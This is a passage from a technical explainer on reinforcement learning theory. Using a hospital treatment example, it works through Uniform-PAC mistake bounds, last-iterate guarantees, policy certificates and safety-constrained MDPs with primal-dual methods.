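For the hospital with the 60% and 50% treatments, S = 1, A = 2 and H = 1. With δ = 0.1, the constant in φ is ln 360, or about 5.89. There is no next state, so the value of a treatment is its observed cure rate plus φ, capped at 1.

In at least 90% of runs, both observed cure rates stay within φ of the true ones forever. In such a run, the better treatment's value never falls below 0.6. The worse treatment's observed rate is at most 0.5 + φ, so its value is at most 0.5 + 2φ. The hospital can choose it only while this is at least 0.6, which means that φ is at least 0.05, or

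n ≤ 400 × (2 ln ln n + 5.89).

This stops being true just above n = 4,048. Once the worse treatment's value is below 0.6, it stays there, because the hospital no longer collects data on that treatment and its bonus is fixed. So at most about 4,050 patients get the worse treatment, even if the hospital treats patients forever, and regret never exceeds about 405.

The cap assumes the worse treatment looks as good as its confidence range allows. The rough calculation used earlier for UCB takes the observed rate as 50% and ignores the better treatment's bonus. For UBEV, it gives about 970 wrong choices over an unlimited run, compared with UCB's 2,760 among the first million patients alone.

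Reducing δ from 10% to 0.1% raises the cap only from 4,050 to about 5,900. The gap between the treatments affects the cap far more. If the worse treatment cured 59% of patients, the cap would be about 440,000, although each wrong choice would then lower the patient's chance of a cure by only 0.01.

UBEV can settle permanently on the wrong treatment, as can any learner that stops exploring, but in this example that is extremely unlikely. If the first 34 patients on the better treatment all failed to recover, its value would drop below 0.5 and the hospital might never use it again. The chance of 34 failures in a row is about one in 34 trillion.

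### The limit for general episodic problems

The proof for problems with many states and steps follows the same reasoning. In runs where the confidence ranges hold, UBEV's optimistic value is at least the true value of the best policy, so the gap is at most this optimistic value minus the true value of UBEV's policy. That difference comes from the errors in UBEV's estimates, weighted by how likely the policy is to reach each state and action.

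States and actions that the policy almost never reaches add little to the gap, and the proof uses a threshold that keeps their total contribution below ε/3. The policy visits the other states and actions often, so their visit counts n rise and the possible errors shrink. After a finite number of episodes, the total of these errors is small enough to keep the gap below ε.

Dann and colleagues obtain the following limit, which holds for every ε at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of ε-mistakes is at most

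(SAH⁴/ε²) × min(1 + εS²A, S).

By the area argument, regret is then at most of the order of H²(√(SAT) + S³A²), again up to logarithms.

They also show that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can have a PAC mistake bound better than the order of SAH³/ε². UBEV's limit is within a factor of H of this, ignoring logarithms, when ε is below 1/(S²A). This is a strict condition, requiring ε below 0.013 with 5 states and 3 actions, and below 0.00001 with 200 states and 3 actions. For larger ε, UBEV's limit can be up to S times as high.

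UBEV's regret bound exceeds the best possible rate, √(H³SAT), by a factor of √H, which UCBVI's bound avoids.

### What the experiment tested

In the experiment where UBEV learned faster than UCBVI, Dann and colleagues ran each algorithm for 10 million episodes on random problems with 5, 50 and 200 states. In these problems, an action usually leads to only a few likely next states, and 85% of the rewards are zero. All algorithms were given the rewards in advance and had to learn only the transition probabilities.

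Besides UCBVI, the rivals included UCRL2 and several algorithms with PAC bounds for one tolerance, set at 0.1.

The evidence is thin, however. The published plots show a single run on one random problem of each size, although Dann and colleagues report that other random seeds gave qualitatively similar results. They also had to alter three of the competing algorithms, MoRMax, Delayed Q-learning and UCFH, which change their policy only after many observations. With the delays that their theory requires, none of the three would have changed its policy in 10 million episodes, even with only 5 states. The researchers shortened the delays by a factor of 1,000 for MoRMax and Delayed Q-learning and by a factor of a million for UCFH.

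This gave the rival algorithms a chance to learn, but it also voided their guarantees, as the experimenters acknowledge in the appendix. Yet the caption of the plots states that all algorithms ran with parameters that meet the requirements of their bounds. The experimenters also did not rederive the constants when they adapted the rivals to episodic problems, though when in doubt they chose smaller ones, which usually helped the rivals.

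The plots show the average reward that each algorithm's current policy would earn, so they compare how fast the algorithms learn. No finite run can show that mistakes end, and this one was also too short to test the theoretical limit. For 5 states and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 75 million mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, which is more than seven times the length of the experiment.

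### When the total loss stays finite

A Uniform-PAC learner can have unbounded regret. The learner with a gap of 10/√k makes finitely many mistakes at every tolerance, but its regret grows like 20√T because the small losses never stop.

This cannot happen when there is a smallest nonzero gap. Suppose again that F(ε) is 100/ε² and H is 1, and that every policy is either optimal or worse than optimal by at least 0.1. Every bar in the sorted diagram then has height zero or at least 0.1, and at most 10,000 bars have nonzero height. The part of the diagram below height 0.1 therefore has an area of at most 1,000, and the part above it has an area of at most 900, so regret never exceeds 1,900. The earlier formula, 20√T − 100, reaches this value at episode 10,000 and then keeps rising.

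If the smallest gap is g and the mistake bound is C/ε², the constant bound on regret is 2C/g − C/H. A problem with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap among the suboptimal ones. UBEV uses only deterministic policies, so on every such problem it has constant regret with probability at least 1 − δ.

The constant can be very large, because a policy's gap can be far smaller than the loss from a single wrong action. In their 2024 paper on constant regret, Zhang and colleagues consider a policy that acts optimally at first and goes wrong only in a state it reaches with a small probability p. If p is 0.001 and the wrong action there loses 0.1, the policy's gap is 0.0001. The constant in the example would then be about two million instead of 1,900. In a bandit, the gap equals the loss from the wrong action, because only one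 action is taken.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the smallest action gap, which is the smallest nonzero loss that a single wrong action causes in any state. They prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order of H² plus the losses from the wrong actions the learner actually takes. When an episode's average total loss is small, its total loss can't vary much, so the actual losses can't stay far below the regret for long.

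Constant regret in this sense holds only with high probability. The constant contains log(1/δ), so setting δ to about 1/T to bound expected regret gives a bound that grows on the order of log T.

### Too many states to count

Researchers have extended Uniform-PAC to much larger problems and to problems where safety is a separate constraint. UBEV needs a separate count for each action in each state, which is useless if most states occur only once. Few patients share the same age, blood pressure and medical history, so the count n would stay at 0 or 1 for nearly all of them. A learner therefore needs an assumed pattern to apply what it learned from one patient to another.

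In *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, He, Zhou and Gu (2021) describe each combination of state and action by d known numbers, called features. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features, with coefficients that the learner has to find. The number of states can be infinite.

In this setting, an action has no separate count of observations, because every observation also provides information about other actions. OFUL, a standard algorithm for linear bandits, fits one regression to all past observations, and the formula for its confidence range includes the logarithm of the number of rounds played. This makes OFUL choose bad actions infinitely often, according to He and colleagues.

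The learner can solve this by sorting past observations into levels, numbered l = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each new observation, it measures how uncertain it would be if it had only a given level's data, and it stores the observation at the lowest level where this uncertainty is above 2^−l. Each level therefore accepts only informative observations and can hold only a finite number of them, which grows roughly like 4^l. The confidence range at a level only has to cover that finite set, so it depends on l and not on how long the learner has run. Each level gives an optimistic estimate of an action's value, and the learner uses the lowest of these estimates.

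With this method, the algorithm FLUTE makes at most on the order of d³H⁵/ε² mistakes larger than ε, for every ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For linear bandits, where H is 1, a simpler version makes at most on the order of d²/ε². FLUTE's regret bound is worse by a factor of √H than that of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for the same problems, but LSVI-UCB isn't Uniform-PAC.

Few real problems are exactly linear. Zhang and colleagues allow the rewards and transition probabilities to differ from the linear formula by up to ζ, and report that FLUTE then loses its Uniform-PAC guarantee. Their algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, checks whether the confidence range at each new level overlaps with the earlier ones, and uses the previous level's estimate if it doesn't. This limits the number of mistakes larger than ε to the order of d³H⁴/ε², but only when ε is above the order of √d · H² · ζ.

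With 10 features, a horizon of 10 and an error ζ of 0.0001, that threshold is about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Smaller mistakes could continue forever, so the guarantee no longer covers mistakes of every size once the model is slightly wrong.

If the smallest action gap Δ is large enough compared with ζ, however, all mistakes eventually stop. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret then stays below a constant of order d³H⁵/Δ. Papini and colleagues obtained constant regret for exactly linear problems in 2021, but their result required the features along good paths to be varied enough. Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't need this condition, which they consider difficult or even impossible to check in practice.

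No constant can bound expected regret on all linear problems. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) prove that for any learner there is a linear problem on which its expected regret is at least of order dH³ log T/Δ. This extends Lai and Robbins's result for bandits to linear problems.

### Beyond linear rewards and transitions

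*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) replaces the linear formula with a more general class of functions. It assumes that the true reward function of a bandit, or the true transition probabilities of an episodic problem, belong to a class given to the learner. The class must have a bounded eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of inputs can be when the value at each input can't be predicted from the values at earlier ones.

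A new input is independent of earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and still differ noticeably on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it. For linear functions of d features, this dimension is on the order of d, because a linear function is determined everywhere by its values at d suitably chosen inputs.

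Wu and colleagues again sort observations into levels by uncertainty. Their limits on mistakes depend on the eluder dimension d_E and on d_K, which measures how many functions it takes to approximate the whole class. They believe these were the first Uniform-PAC guarantees beyond the linear case.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) assumes instead that, for every policy, the total reward expected after an action is linear in the features. This doesn't require linear transition probabilities, and adding more features cannot make it false. The algorithm estimates these totals from the rewards that followed an action, but this data becomes outdated if the learner later changes how it acts in the states that came afterwards. The algorithm therefore freezes its choice in a state once it has enough data there for a given level of accuracy, and uses only the part of an episode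 that follows the last exploratory action.

The method works only if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Rewards and starting states can be random. With random transitions, one episode shows only one of the paths that could follow an action, and the others might lead to poorly explored states. Ke and colleagues leave this case open. They tested a version for a single tolerance on two simple simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and an inverted pendulum. Freezing improved its performance, averaged over five random seeds, but they did not test the Uniform-PAC version.

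| Algorithm | Main assumption | Limit on ε-mistakes, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| UBEV | Finitely many states and actions | SAH⁴/ε² for ε below 1/(S²A) |
| FLUTE | Linear rewards and transitions | d³H⁵/ε² |
| Cert-LSVI-UCB | Approximately linear rewards and transitions, with error ζ | d³H⁴/ε² for ε above the order of √d · H² · ζ |
| F-UPAC-OFUL | Bandit with rewards from a known class of bounded eluder dimension | d_K d_E/ε² |
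| F-UPAC-VTR | Transitions from a known class whose value functions have bounded eluder dimension | H³d_K d_E/ε² |
| Frozen policy iteration | Linear action values for every policy, no randomness in transitions | d²H⁶/ε² |

### Deep networks

None of these theorems gives a usable guarantee for the deep networks that many current learners rely on. FLUTE and frozen policy iteration need features fixed in advance, but a deep network learns its features during training. The theorem of Wu and colleagues could apply to a class of neural networks, but only if that class had a bounded eluder dimension and contained the true reward function or transition probabilities. A designer can't assume either condition for a large network trained on patient records.

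The proofs also assume that the learner can solve its planning problem. For a general class of functions, this can mean searching for the most optimistic function that fits the data. Even with linear features, the running time of FLUTE and frozen policy iteration grows at least quadratically with the number of episodes.

In 2017, Dann and colleagues described learning with a class that doesn't contain the truth as a major, long-standing open challenge that theory must address to be useful for practical large-scale algorithms. Zhang and colleagues' result for approximately linear problems addresses a small part of this challenge, since it allows a small error of known form. A designer who uses a deep network usually has no bound on the error, so they cannot work out the tolerance below which mistakes might never stop.

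## How many mistakes does a finite bound allow, and when may they come?

A finite mistake bound helps a hospital only if it is lower than the number of patients the hospital will ever treat. A bound of a million mistakes doesn't restrict a learner over a million episodes, because the learner can make at most one mistake per episode.

### The bound in patients

In the smallest problem of the 2017 experiment, with 5 states, 3 actions and a horizon of 10, an episode's reward can reach 10, so the tolerance of 0.1 is 1% of the maximum. The lower bound that Dann and colleagues proved for every algorithm, of order SAH³/ε², is then

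5 × 3 × 10³ / 0.1² = 1,500,000 episodes.

UBEV's upper bound of 75 million mistakes is 50 times higher. A hospital that treats 10,000 patients with the illness each year would take 150 years to treat 1.5 million and 7,500 years to treat 75 million. UBEV could make a mistake with every patient for those 7,500 years without exceeding its bound.

These numbers are only orders of magnitude, because both omit constants and UBEV's also omits logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds only for tolerances below a threshold that the theorem doesn't specify, so it might not apply at 0.1. It also describes the hardest problem of this size, which combines many bandits whose best arm is difficult to identify. The learner spends half of each episode on the bandits and the other half collecting the reward, so one wrong choice can reduce the reward by an amount on the order of H. On an easier problem, a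 learner may make far fewer mistakes.

The results also depend heavily on the tolerance. If the hospital counts only gaps above 1, which is 10% of the maximum reward, the same formulas give 15,000 and 750,000.

### A finite cap over a limited working life

In the hospital with the 60% and 50% treatments, UBEV gives the worse one to at most about 4,050 patients over an unlimited run, in at least 90% of runs. UCB gives it to roughly 2,760 of the first million patients and never stops giving it. UCB's mistakes become rarer over time, however, so it would pass 4,050 only after about 600 million patients.

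This comparison doesn't rank the two algorithms, because 4,050 is a worst-case cap and 2,760 is a typical count. UBEV has the lower figure when both are measured the same way, with 970 against 2,760 by the rough calculation and 4,050 against 22,000 by the proven bounds. But the comparison still shows that an algorithm with a finite cap need not make fewer errors during the years a hospital operates.

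The hospital that errs at the powers of two is a more extreme case. It makes 20 mistakes in its first million patients, and its 4,050th mistake falls on a patient whose number has more than 1,200 digits. No real learner could copy this hospital, but its patients would be better off than those of many learners that eventually stop making mistakes.

### Large mistakes in late episodes

A mistake count ignores the order of the episodes. Swapping a learner's gaps in episodes 3 and 3,000,000 leaves N_ε unchanged for every ε. Suppose a Uniform-PAC learner has a limit of 100/ε² on N_ε, and H is 1. It can then use the worst possible policy, with a gap of 1, in 100 episodes, whether those are the first 100 or the 100 that follow episode ten million.

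For every error tolerance, Uniform-PAC guarantees that mistakes larger than the tolerance eventually stop, but it doesn't limit how late the last one can come. For any M, a learner that uses the worst policy in episode M and the best policy in every other episode satisfies the same bound on the number of mistakes. Liu and colleagues warn that such a late mistake could be catastrophic in safety-critical settings.

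### A limit on every episode

The uniform last-iterate guarantee of Liu and colleagues limits each gap separately. (The "last iterate" is the learner's latest policy, as opposed to an average over all its policies.) A learner has this guarantee for a failure probability δ if there is a function F such that

P(Δ_t ≤ F(δ, t) for every episode t) ≥ 1 − δ.

F must be polynomial in log(1/δ) and depend on t through a power of log t times a power of 1/t. The definition allows the exponent of 1/t to be zero, but the guarantee is useful only if F shrinks as t grows.

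Suppose the limit F on the gap in episode t is 10/√t. Then in at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs, no gap after episode 10,000 exceeds 0.1, and no gap after episode 1,000,000 exceeds 0.01. For any ε, ε-mistakes can occur only before episode 100/ε², so there are fewer than 100/ε² of them. In those runs, this holds for every ε at once, so the learner is Uniform-PAC. For a limit of c/t^κ, the same argument gives at most (c/ε)^(1/κ) mistakes, and logarithms in F add only logarithmic factors.

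Adding up the limits also bounds the regret, which is at most 20√T for F = 10/√t. If the smallest nonzero gap is Δ, no episode after episode 100/Δ² is suboptimal, and regret never exceeds 200/Δ. As with Uniform-PAC, these bounds hold only with high probability.

The reverse is not true. A Uniform-PAC learner can have a single gap of 1 in episode ten million, where the bound 10/√t allows a gap of only about 0.003.

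No bound on a learner's gap can hold for all bandits and shrink faster than 1/√t, apart from logarithmic factors. If every gap were at most c/t^0.6, for example, regret would be at most 2.5c · T^0.4. But every algorithm has regret of order √T on some bandit, which exceeds this for large T. Liu and colleagues therefore call a bound near-optimal if it shrinks like 1/√t up to logarithmic factors. On a fixed problem, a learner can do better, because its gap can reach zero and stay there.

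### Elimination

An elimination algorithm permanently discards actions that its data show to be worse than another. Liu and colleagues proved that several existing algorithms of this kind already have a near-optimal last-iterate guarantee. One of them, successive elimination, works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of remaining arms, which at first contains all K of them.
2. It tries the remaining arms in turn, so that their numbers of tries differ by at most one.
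3. After n tries, it allows each arm's observed average an error of √(ln(4Kn²/δ) / 2n) in either direction.
4. If the highest plausible value of one arm is below the lowest plausible value of another, it drops the lower arm for good.

With probability at least 1 − δ, these ranges always contain the true averages, so the learner never drops the best arm. A bad arm stays on the list only while its range overlaps the best arm's. Since the learner tries all remaining arms equally often, the ranges keep shrinking until it drops the bad arm. Liu and colleagues show that the gap in round t is at most √(14K · ln(4Kt²/δ) / t).

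With a δ of 10%, the hospital's ranges must separate by the time each treatment has had about 19,300 patients. So in at least 90% of runs, everyone after about patient 38,600 gets the better treatment. If the observed cure rates happened to equal the true ones, the hospital would drop the worse treatment after about 4,200 patients on each, or about 8,400 in total.

Another version works in phases. In phase l, it tries each remaining arm about 2^(2l+1) · ln(4Kl²/δ) times and then drops every arm whose average in that phase is more than 2^−l below the best. Each phase needs about four times as much data as the one before and is twice as accurate, so the gap falls like 1/√t.

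If there are infinitely many arms, the learner cannot try each one. For linear bandits with d features, Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm that picks at most d of the remaining arms in each phase. It picks them so that the features of any other remaining arm are a linear combination of theirs, without large coefficients. Accurate estimates for the chosen arms therefore give accurate estimates for the rest, and the gap at step t is at most of order √(d³/t), up to logarithmic factors.

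### The last mistake of an optimistic learner

UCB has no shrinking guarantee, because it keeps returning to the worse treatment at the full gap of 0.1. The algorithm lil'UCB avoids this with a bonus similar to UBEV's,

√((ln ln n + ln(6/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the arm. It tries bad arms only finitely often and has a near-optimal Uniform-PAC bound. Even so, Liu and colleagues proved that its last mistake can come too late for a near-optimal last-iterate guarantee.

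Suppose every use of the better treatment scored exactly 0.6 and every use of the worse one exactly 0.5, with δ at 10%. After 594 tries, the worse treatment's value is about 0.60007. The better treatment's value is 0.6 plus a bonus that shrinks with every use, so it falls below 0.60007 after about 1.4 billion patients. The next patient gets the worse treatment, whose value then drops just below 0.6, and the hospital never uses it again. About 565 of the 595 patients who get the worse treatment are among the first million, and the other 30 are spread over more than a billion.

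In general, just before the worse arm's last use, its value exceeds the better arm's true average by at most on the order of Δ². The better arm's bonus has to shrink below this margin first, which takes on the order of 1/Δ⁴ rounds, ignoring logarithms. A near-optimal guarantee would require the last mistake to come within about 1/Δ² rounds. If the last mistake comes at round t, the gap is therefore on the order of t^(−1/4), instead of the t^(−1/2) that a near-optimal guarantee would require. For the hospital, the inequality in the proof implies that the last mistake comes after at least 116,000 patients. The actual delay is much longer because the worse treatment's value happens to end up very close to 0.6.

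Liu and colleagues state that the result extends to other optimistic algorithms with a bonus of similar form. They leave open whether lil'UCB has any weaker guarantee that still shrinks with t.

With the same fixed rewards, the three algorithms compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Patients given the worse treatment | Last wrong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination | About 4,200 | Near patient 8,400 |
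| lil'UCB | 595 | After about 1.4 billion patients |
| UCB | About 2,490 in the first million, without a final limit | Never |

Successive elimination stops much earlier than lil'UCB but makes seven times as many wrong choices. Its wider confidence ranges explain part of the difference. With lil'UCB's ranges, it would still need about 2,460 patients on each treatment, four times as many as lil'UCB, because it must wait until the two ranges no longer overlap. An optimistic learner like lil'UCB stops using a treatment once that treatment's upper limit falls below the better treatment's value.

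Liu and colleagues expect UCB's regret to overtake that of elimination, but with these rewards that would take more than a billion patients, and lil'UCB's regret would never overtake it. Elimination makes more sense for a hospital that can supervise its first 8,400 patients closely and wants no experiments afterwards. If the hospital only wanted to harm as few patients as possible, it would choose lil'UCB.

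### The price in episodic problems

For problems with several states and steps, Liu and colleagues apply elimination to whole policies. Their algorithm starts with every deterministic policy and works in phases. In each phase, it temporarily replaces the real rewards, which are known in advance, with rewards for visiting states and trying actions on which it has little data. It explores only with policies it hasn't yet dropped, so the exploration also respects the limit on the gap. It then uses its model of the environment to estimate the value of each remaining policy and drops those clearly worse than the best.

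A problem with 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps has 3^50 deterministic policies, or about 7 × 10²³. If the learner had to try each one, the guarantee would be worthless. Because a single model serves to evaluate all of them, the guarantee depends only on the logarithm of this number, which is about 55. The gap in episode t is then at most of the order of

√(S³AH⁵ / t) · log(tSAH/δ).

If we ignore constants and the logarithm, this falls below 0.1 after 3.75 billion episodes, 50 times UBEV's limit on the number of mistakes. Including the logarithm raises the number of episodes to trillions. The algorithm must also evaluate each policy on its list, so nobody could run it even on this small problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is computationally inefficient and leave a practical version to future work.

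Other research on last-iterate convergence often addresses a different problem. Liu and colleagues note that methods for optimising constrained decision processes often assume extra knowledge of the value functions and don't have to learn an unknown environment. The 2026 paper by Hait and colleagues on repeated games is closer to the hospital's problem, because its players have to learn the payoffs while they play.

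### Announcing the gap in advance

A learner can also warn its users before a bad episode. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the learner output certificates before each episode, giving an upper limit on the optimality gap of the policy it is about to use and a range for that policy's expected reward. A hospital could then step in if the limit on the gap were too high or the expected reward too low.

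With probability at least 1 − δ, the certificates must be correct in every episode. A learner could achieve this by always announcing a gap of at most H, so the definition also requires the certificates to improve. In the stronger version, for every ε, the number of certificates above ε must stay below a finite limit. Since the true gap is never larger than a correct certificate, such a learner is also Uniform-PAC. A weaker version limits only the sum of the certificates, which gives a regret bound.

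Their algorithm for finite problems, ORLC, computes the certificates while it plans. Like UBEV, it plans backwards and picks the action with the highest upper estimate of its value, but it also calculates a lower estimate of what its chosen policy will earn. The certificate is the difference between the two estimates at the start of the episode. The best policy is worth at most the upper estimate and the chosen policy at least the lower one, so the gap between their values can't exceed the certificate.

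In a bandit, the certificate is the width of the chosen treatment's confidence range. Suppose a hospital used lil'UCB's ranges to issue certificates in the example with fixed rewards. Just before the 595th wrong treatment, certificates for the better treatment would be about 0.00014. For the patient about to get the worse treatment, the certificate would jump to 0.2, twice the true gap. The mistake would still happen, after 1.4 billion patients, but the hospital would know about it before treating the patient.

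The lower estimates also help ORLC to learn. An optimistic learner has to allow for the possibility that it overrates later states, and the difference between its upper and lower estimates tells it by how much. ORLC issues at most on the order of

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε

certificates above ε, up to logarithmic factors, if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. For the small problem above, this is 900,000. If the probabilities can differ between steps, as they can for UBEV, each state has to count as H separate states, and the result is 76.5 million, slightly more than UBEV's 75 million. ORLC matches the best possible rate only at much smaller tolerances, of about 0.002 or less in this case.

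Dann, Li and colleagues also designed a version for patients with different medical backgrounds, in which rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the patient. They tested it in a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions, a horizon of 5 and 10 features. Halfway through the four million episodes, they changed the mix of cases. Both the true gaps and the certificates rose sharply, and the correlation between them was 0.94. In this simulation, then, the certificates detected a sudden drop in performance. But a high correlation doesn't mean the certificates were close to the true gaps, because certificates a hundred times too high could have the same correlation.

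This version has only the weaker guarantee. Dann, Li and colleagues prove that for any ε below 1 there is a problem on which it issues certificates of at least ε infinitely often, with probability 1. In their example, two kinds of case alternate forever. The algorithm's confidence ranges contain a logarithm that keeps growing, so the high certificates become rarer but never stop, like UCB's wrong choices. A high certificate doesn't prove the gap is large, but the hospital would have to keep responding to these warnings.

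Steier recommends that a team collect data until the certificate falls below the team's tolerance, then deploy the current policy. However, Steier's definition applies the failure probability δ to each episode separately. A team that waits for the first low certificate needs all the certificates to be correct at once, as the 2018 definition requires. Otherwise, the first low certificate could be low only because it is wrong.

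Certificates bound the expected reward, so a patient can't use them to predict how their own treatment will turn out. Dann, Li and colleagues suggest extending them to cover the risk of unusually bad outcomes.

When the hospital steps in, the learner also loses the data it would have collected. If the hospital overrode the 595th wrong treatment, the worse treatment's count would stay at 594 and the learner would propose it again for the next patient. Early on, every certificate is high, so a hospital that overrode every proposal with a high certificate would never find out whether an untried treatment was better.

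## Does the same gap appear when safety is a separate constraint?

So far, harm has counted only by lowering the reward, but a designer can instead measure it separately and limit it. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action has a cost, which represents harm, as well as a reward. A policy is allowed only if its expected total cost per episode stays within a fixed limit, and the learner looks for the allowed policy with the highest expected reward. The costs and transition probabilities are unknown at first, so the learner cannot yet determine which policies are allowed.

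Suppose the hospital has a mild treatment that cures 60% of patients and causes complications in 2%, and a strong one that cures 80% and causes complications in 12%. The hospital's complication rate must not exceed 7%. Using only the strong treatment breaks this limit, while using only the mild one stays below it. The best allowed policy chooses between them by tossing a fair coin for each patient, which cures 70% and causes complications in exactly 7%. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to be random.

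The limit applies to a policy's expected cost, not to any particular patient's outcome. If the hospital treats a million people with the coin-tossing policy, about 70,000 will have complications, none of which counts as a violation.

### Adding up violations

The excess in an episode is the expected cost of the learner's policy minus the limit. The simplest measure of safety over time is the sum of these excesses, called the cumulative constraint violation. Researchers usually look for an algorithm for which both this sum and the reward regret grow more slowly than T.

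Unlike the optimality gap in earlier sections, the excess over a safety limit can be negative, so a safe episode can cancel an unsafe one. Suppose a learner exceeds the limit by 1 in every odd episode and stays 1 below it in every even one. Its total violation is 1 after an odd number of episodes and 0 after an even number. The learner therefore satisfies even a constant bound on total violation while breaking the limit in every other episode.

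Regret has the same weakness here, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best allowed policy. If the hospital gives the strong treatment to every odd-numbered patient and the mild one to every even-numbered patient, its reward gaps alternate between −0.1 and 0.1, so its regret never rises above zero. Its total violation also stays at or below 0.05.

Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations" and define stricter totals that add only the positive parts. Researchers call these totals strong and the ordinary ones weak. The alternating hospital has a strong violation of 25,000 after a million patients, because half of its policies exceed the limit by 0.05. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) justify the stricter total with the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make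 up for a crash by driving very carefully afterwards.

Strong violation never decreases, so it behaves like ordinary regret, and a sublinear bound on it still allows infinitely many violations. If the hospital gave the strong treatment to every patient whose number is a perfect square and tossed the coin for everyone else, its strong violation would grow like 0.05√T, but the violations would never stop.

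The strong total also depends on when the excess is calculated. The alternating and coin-tossing hospitals give the strong treatment to the same share of patients, and the expected number of complications is 70,000 per million patients at both. Only the alternating hospital has violations, because the coin toss is part of the coin-tossing hospital's policy and the excess for that policy is an average over both outcomes.

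### Why a price on harm makes the learner swing

Efroni and colleagues found algorithms whose strong regret and strong violation both grow like √T. Before each episode, these algorithms solve a linear program that covers every state, action and step, which is too slow for large problems. Practitioners usually prefer primal-dual methods, which also work with neural networks. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the weak regret and weak violation of primal-dual methods, and they left bounds on the strong versions as an open question.

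A primal-dual method puts a price λ on the cost and tries to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − limit).

After each episode, the algorithm raises the penalty for complications if the policy exceeded the limit and lowers it if the policy stayed below. In the hospital example, the strong treatment cures 0.2 more patients on average and causes 0.1 more complications, so the two treatments are equally good when the penalty is 2 per complication. The strong treatment is better if the penalty is lower, and the mild one is better if it is higher.

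Suppose the hospital always picks the better treatment at the current price, which starts just below 2. It gives the strong treatment and exceeds the limit, so the price rises above 2. The next patient gets the mild treatment, the price falls back below 2, and the cycle repeats forever. The two treatments average out to the right mixture, but the hospital never uses that mixture for any single patient. Changing the price in smaller steps doesn't help, because the hospital still picks one treatment or the other at every price.

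Many primal-dual methods adjust the policy gradually, but they still overshoot. The penalty on the strong treatment keeps rising while more than half of the patients get it. The penalty is therefore highest when the share has fallen to exactly half, so the share keeps falling. The penalty then falls until the share is back at half. At that point the penalty is at its lowest, so the share rises too far.

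Regularisation damps these swings. It adds a small reward for randomising, which discourages extreme policies, and a small penalty on the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the safety constraint), which pulls the multiplier towards zero. A number τ sets the strength of both.

The penalty that damps the multiplier λ also makes the learner settle slightly above the safety limit. λ stops changing only when the excess over the limit equals τλ, where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.001 and λ near 2, the hospital would settle at a complication rate of about 7.2%, exceeding the limit by about 0.2 percentage points with every patient. The designer therefore has to choose a small τ or reduce it over time, but this also weakens the damping.

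### The first strong bound for a primal-dual method

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that a primal-dual method can keep both strong totals sublinear. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, any number of constraints, and a number of episodes T fixed in advance. With τ set to T^(−1/7), both totals are, with high probability, at most on the order of T^0.93.

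A growth rate of T^0.93 is barely sublinear. For a million episodes, T^0.93 is about 380,000, so with a tolerance of 0.1, the counting inequality allows up to 3.8 million violations, more than the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limit doesn't fall below T until T reaches about 200 trillion.

Müller and colleagues write that their algorithm is the first of its kind guaranteed not to "keep violating constraints indefinitely". Their bound doesn't prove this, because it covers a run of fixed length and a sublinear total of violations can keep growing. Elsewhere they describe the result more accurately, as a guarantee of approximate safety in most episodes.

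Müller and colleagues tested the regularised method on small random problems with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one constraint. They generated the constraint to conflict with the reward, because otherwise a learner could easily satisfy it. Efroni and colleagues' unregularised method kept oscillating across the constraint limit, while the regularised method's oscillations died down. The unregularised method did better on the weak totals and worse on the strong ones, so cancellation does occur in practice. However, Müller and colleagues chose the settings by trial, because with the settings from the theory the benefit would take many more episodes to appear.

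Later in 2024, Stradi and colleagues reduced both rates to √T without regularisation. Their method uses only two penalty weights, zero and a maximum. The learner applies the maximum if the policy just used appears to exceed the limit even under an optimistic estimate, and zero otherwise, so staying far below the limit does not offset later violations.

The maximum penalty per unit of excess is (H + 1)/ρ, where ρ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the limit. In the hospital, ρ is 0.05, so the maximum penalty is 40, while the treatments tie at a penalty of 2. A policy therefore cannot gain enough extra cures to make up for exceeding the limit. The learner has to know ρ in advance. Müller and colleagues also include such a margin in their theorem's settings, although they describe their algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the problem.

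### A finite number of violations of every size

A √T bound on strong violation still allows infinitely many violations. In *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) rule this out for violations above any fixed size. They count the episodes whose reward gap exceeds ε and, separately, those whose cost exceeds the limit by more than ε, and prove a Uniform-PAC guarantee that covers both counts together.

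UOpt-RPGPD combines regularisation with an exploration bonus modelled on UBEV's. It reduces τ as k^(−1/7) in episode k, so the bias gradually disappears, and it shrinks its learning steps even faster. Because these settings don't depend on T, the algorithm can run forever. Both the reward gap and the violation tend to zero, although a small violation could still occur in every episode.

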